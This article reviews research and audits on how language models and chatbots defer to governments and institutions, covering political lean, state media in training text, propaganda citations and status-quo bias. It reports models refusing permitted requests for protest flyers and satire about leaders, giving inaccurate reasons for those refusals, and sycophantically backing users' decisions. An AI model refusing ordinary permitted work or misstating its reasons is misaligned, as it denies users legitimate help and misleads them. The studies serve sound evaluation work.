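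The custom versions followed their instructions, so the result is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.1 would trust such papers on its own. Giving it the same papers without the instructions would test that. The study does show that a model's agreement with experts depends on how the model is set up. A company that builds a health chatbot on a model that scored well can't assume the score still applies after adding its own documents and instructions.

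### Does training for truth make models lean left?

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment suggesting that truthfulness and partisan lean might be hard to separate. The researchers trained reward models, which score answers during preference training, in three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

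Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or differences in style in the training data explained the lean. Political content was rare, at about 2% in one collection and under 1% in the others, and they had removed what they found. To test for style, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for one collection but not for the other three.

Hagendorff (2025) offers a third explanation in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that an honest model will score as left-leaning because it accepts the expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which the right rejects more often. He argues that training a model to be harmless has the same effect, because the left emphasizes avoiding harm and exclusion.

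The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. If scientific consensus were the cause, the truth-trained models should have leaned furthest left on subjects like climate change. But their lean on climate was less than a third of their lean on labor unions, where no scientific consensus favors the left. They leaned right on taxes and the death penalty.

The test statements may be part of the cause. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair, and it may have made the left-leaning statements sound more like the reference works that the reward models had learned to score highly. This is plausible given Tam's later finding that an "institutional voice" inside Llama 3.1 points toward the Democrats. A model that uses only short runs of words could miss such a difference in tone.

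Later work supports the link between left lean and model size more than the link between left lean and truth. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Larger models usually know more, but they also differ from smaller ones in training data and in how developers refine them. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, a large model, was 3.3 points more accurate when the published result favored markets.

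## Audits of deployed chatbots

Most people use language models as products, which combine a model with the company's instructions, safety filters and often a web search. Auditors question such a product as a user would and record its answers, which can reveal behavior that a test of the model alone would miss. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) typed the same questions into four chatbots' websites from Manchester and from Bern. The odds that an answer cited a source controlled by the Russian government were less than half as high from Manchester as from Bern.

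An audit can't show why a chatbot gave an answer. The cause may be the training text, preference training, a company instruction, a filter or search results, and the company can change most of these without notice. Some audits also leave out part of the product because they reach the model through an API, a connection for programmers that bypasses the company's own app.

Audits are still useful for finding out which institutions chatbots follow when institutions disagree. Most of the evidence concerns governments, which often contradict each other.

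### Refusing to criticize rulers

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 it sent ten models seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions per place, repeating each request five times. It sent all the requests in English through APIs from Australia and received 13,524 answers.

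Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Most of the difference came from some of the models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
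| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models' stated reasons were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for flyers against Turkey's president, once on the grounds that it doesn't make flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. When asked for a flyer against the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited the laws that make insulting him a crime, although they don't apply to a user in Australia.

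Restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The models may avoid anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China. (The Board's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models contradict its main results, apparently because it attached them to the wrong models. The Claude figures are consistent.)

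A model can refuse to criticize a government without agreeing with it. For example, it may decline to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince because the flyer could endanger the user, yet still reject the Saudi government's claims. Answers to the Board's yes-or-no questions support this distinction. Among the answers that took a position, models were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places than in restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused requests for critical material only when they concerned restrictive places, but it never recommended supporting a government or leader in those places.

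Models were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. These answers may reflect caution rather than approval, since 57% came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive places. An auditor who scored only the flyers or the protest question would conclude that Llama defers to restrictive governments, while one who scored only the question about support would conclude the opposite.

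The models also did not treat all restrictive governments alike. DeepSeek-R1 gave favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions 84% of the time, compared with 2% for Turkish ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favorable to China in all 60 of its answers.

### State media in the training text

The Board asked its questions only in English. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models' answers about governments change with the language of the question, and traced part of the difference to training text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had already found that most models rated authoritarian leaders more favorably in Mandarin, but could not identify the cause.

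The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from the state's articles, so their training data probably included these phrases.

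Next, the researchers trained copies of an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. One copy got articles scripted by the government, another got other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same dates, and a third got ordinary web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model answered that China was an autocracy when asked whether it was one, while the copy trained on the most scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

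Of these studies, this one comes closest to the retraining that a full test of the counterfactual would need. It shows that what a government publishes can change a model's answers even when the prompt names no source, but not that the model gives text extra weight because a government wrote it. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, so a model would often have had no sign of who wrote the text. The same articles from a private company might have had the same effect.

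To test commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive in Chinese. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that this depends on the definition when asked in Chinese.

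The last study in *State Media Influences LLM Responses* covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than their answers in English. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favorable 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom and 54% for those with the most, as judged by other language models. This is only a correlation, and people in unfree countries may also write favorably about their government out of conviction or fear, without copying state media.

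Waight and colleagues also ran a smaller study of public health guidance, using 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that health agencies can influence models in the same way, especially where one country dominates a language. A parent who asks about childhood vaccines in Hungarian may therefore get an answer closer to Hungary's schedule than one who asks in English. This could help parents who live in Hungary but mislead Hungarian speakers elsewhere, such as in Toronto.

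### Home countries and the trouble with a single score

The developer's nationality might matter as well as the language. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable). They collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses per model through the companies' APIs over three days in March 2025.

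The results were mixed. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still, and its highest country ratings went to Taiwan and Japan. The model from Mistral, a French company, rated Macron no higher than the others did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelensky very highly even while Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes it, was criticizing him. Language made a difference here too, since DeepSeek rated both Xi and China more favorably in Chinese than in English.

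DeepSeek also produced written reasoning, which described Xi as a sensitive topic and included a plan to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the developer imposed a rule. That is plausible, but a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, as Claude's refusals show.

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned GPT-4o and DeepSeek a favorability rating for a leader and then asked how much they agreed with false statements. The higher the assigned rating, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. Because the researchers assigned the attitude, the result mainly shows that the models can play a consistent role. It doesn't show that a model's own preferences lead it to believe falsehoods.

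Differences by language are a serious problem for any single deference score. Suppose government A affirms a claim and government B denies it. If a model agrees with the claim 70% of the time in A's language and 30% in B's, its average is 50%. A model that agrees half the time in both languages has the same average, though it favors neither government. To distinguish the two models, an auditor needs a separate deference score for each combination of government and language. The 40-point difference between languages isn't a deference score either, because texts in the two languages differ in many other ways.

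### Foreign propaganda and gaps in coverage

Some audits test whether chatbots repeat foreign governments' false claims. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

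This is encouraging for users, but it provides little evidence about deference. Every story was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything a foreign government said would have got a perfect score.

NewsGuard had reported a worse result in March 2025, with 33% of chatbot answers repeating false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or find in searches. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had designed them to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim only to warn against it.

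Their own audit put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. These were usually different answers. Gemini never cited a Pravda site but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, mostly while casting doubt on the claim. Counting citations is therefore a poor way to measure which sources' claims a chatbot supports.

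Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable coverage. If so, chatbots should cite Pravda more often when asked obscure questions.

| Type of question | Example | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| NewsGuard's questions | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 14 of 160 |
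| Claims found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories in Armenia? | 20 of 160 |

The pattern fits, but the researchers wrote the third group of questions to match particular Pravda stories, so a search engine might return those stories because the words match, even if good coverage existed. Data voids and deliberate flooding can also work together, since flooding has the most effect where nobody else has written anything. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, but note that the network copies everything and doesn't concentrate on obscure topics.

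If data voids are the cause, a chatbot that repeats a Kremlin claim may be repeating the only account it finds rather than deferring to the Kremlin. The same could happen with a city health department that is the only source on a local outbreak. An auditor could test this with topics on which the only account comes from an anonymous blog. If the chatbot accepts the blog's claims as readily as official claims, the lack of alternatives explains its answers better than the source's authority does.

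### Conspiracy theories and official accounts

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, posing as a casually curious user. Five of the theories were old, such as the claim that the US government planned the September 11 attacks, and four were recent, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The chatbots usually described the theories as conspiracy theories and countered them with facts. The main exception was Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode", which also sent users to websites that promote the theories. Gemini 1.5 Flash often declined to answer.

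The researchers counted it as a problem when a chatbot presented alternatives to "the official narrative" on an equal footing with it, and as a good sign when it pointed users to government sources, official inquiries, journals or respected news outlets. For most of the nine theories this does no harm, because the official account is right. But it means that a chatbot could do well for either of two reasons:

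| | Official account is right | Official account is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that follows the evidence | Rejects the conspiracy theory | Accepts it |
| Chatbot that follows officials | Rejects the conspiracy theory | Rejects it |

Only cases in the last column separate deference to institutional authority from partisan lean, and the audit contained no clear ones. Real cases exist, such as the secret US surveillance programs that officials denied until 2013, but current models will have learned how those cases turned out.

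Chatbots tended not to take a firm position on the assassination of John F. Kennedy and mentioned several possible culprits, which FitzGerald and colleagues treated as a weakness in the chatbots' safeguards. But the researchers also accept that many questions about the case remain open. The Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, while a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. A panel of scientists later rejected the sound recording behind much of the committee's case, so the Commission's account is still better supported. But a chatbot that mentions this official disagreement isn't necessarily promoting a conspiracy theory.

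The audit's results also show a possible partisan lean, which the researchers did not investigate. The chatbots pushed back less on the theories that Donald Trump staged an attempt on his life and rigged the 2024 election than on the theories about Hurricane Milton and Barack Obama's birthplace. Theories that accuse Trump probably appeal more to Democrats. The age of the theories doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Hurricane Milton theory was also only weeks old. Gemini tends to avoid election questions, which explains part of it. With so few theories on each side, differences between the events could easily explain the rest.

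### Preferring whatever is already in place

A chatbot may also side with a government because it favors existing arrangements. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with more than 7,500 questions, mostly about choices that affect the climate, and nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered "yes" 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

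A general habit of answering "no" can't explain the gap, because it would lower both figures. 404 Media described a study in which the four models tested did lean toward "no" on everyday moral questions, by about 10 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for people. Auditors who ask only about new policies could easily mistake this habit for a preference for the status quo.

Some of the 36-point gap may be reasonable, because ending a plan wastes what people have already spent on it. Some may be sycophancy, since the models were also about twice as likely to back a decision the user had already made. Testing plans that belong to someone other than the user would help separate these causes.

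The study also found that the models recommended electric cars less often than people in both Norway and Canada were already buying them. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, sees this as a bias that slows change. Outdated training text could produce the same result, since electric cars had a smaller share of sales a few years ago.

An audit of deference needs a control for this preference, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a suitable one. A model chooses between two options, one labeled as the status quo, and then chooses again with the label on the other option. If the model's choice moves with the label, the content of the options can't explain the choice.

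To measure deference as well, an auditor would also vary which plans an agency supports. Suppose a model approves plans at these invented rates:

| | Agency supports the plan | Agency opposes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Already in place | 80% | 60% |
| New | 45% | 25% |

Here the preference for the status quo adds 35 points and deference adds 20. Auditors who compared only existing plans the agency supports with new plans it opposes would find a gap of 55 points and might attribute all of it to deference. The other two combinations, existing plans the agency opposes and new plans it supports, occur whenever an agency tries to change a policy.

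### Who wrote the questions and the answer key

The results of an audit depend heavily on who chose the questions and what they accepted as a good answer.

| Audit | Who chose the questions | What counted as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | The Board | Doing what the user asked, with neutral or flattering flyers and poems counted as refusals |
| Waight and colleagues | The researchers, plus real questions from users | None; judges chose the answer more favorable to a government |
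| Chang and colleagues | The researchers, adapting opinion surveys and fact-checks | None for the ratings; disagreement with the false statements |
| Huo | NPR and NewsGuard | Debunking the false story |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The researchers, with 5 of 13 questions from NewsGuard | Not confirming the claim |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | The researchers | Countering the theory and citing established sources |
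| University of Waterloo | The researchers | None; equal support for old and new plans would show no bias |

An audit's answer key can come from institutions. Chang and colleagues relied on fact-checkers, and FitzGerald and colleagues relied on sources including official inquiries and respected news outlets. A chatbot that simply repeated those sources would score very well, so a high score can't show whether it weighed any evidence. By contrast, some of the claims Alyukov and colleagues used were too obscure for anyone to have debunked publicly, which makes "there is no evidence for this" a better answer than a flat "no".

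None of these audits asked about a dispute between institutions in the same country, such as the one between the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics over vaccines and autism. An auditor could ask chatbots the same questions every day and wait for an agency to change its position. Suppose agreement with the agency's old statement falls from 95% to 80% in the week after the change, while agreement with an unchanged statement on another of its pages falls from 95% to 92%. The change would account for about 12 of the 15 points, unless the company updated the chatbot in a way that affected only one of the topics.

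Even those 12 points would not all be deference to the agency, because such a change also prompts news stories and protests from other experts, which a chatbot with search will find too. Recording which pages each answer cites would help, although the Pravda results show that a chatbot can cite a page without repeating its claims as true. For a stricter test, a developer could run the same chatbot on two stored copies of the web that differ only in the agency's page.
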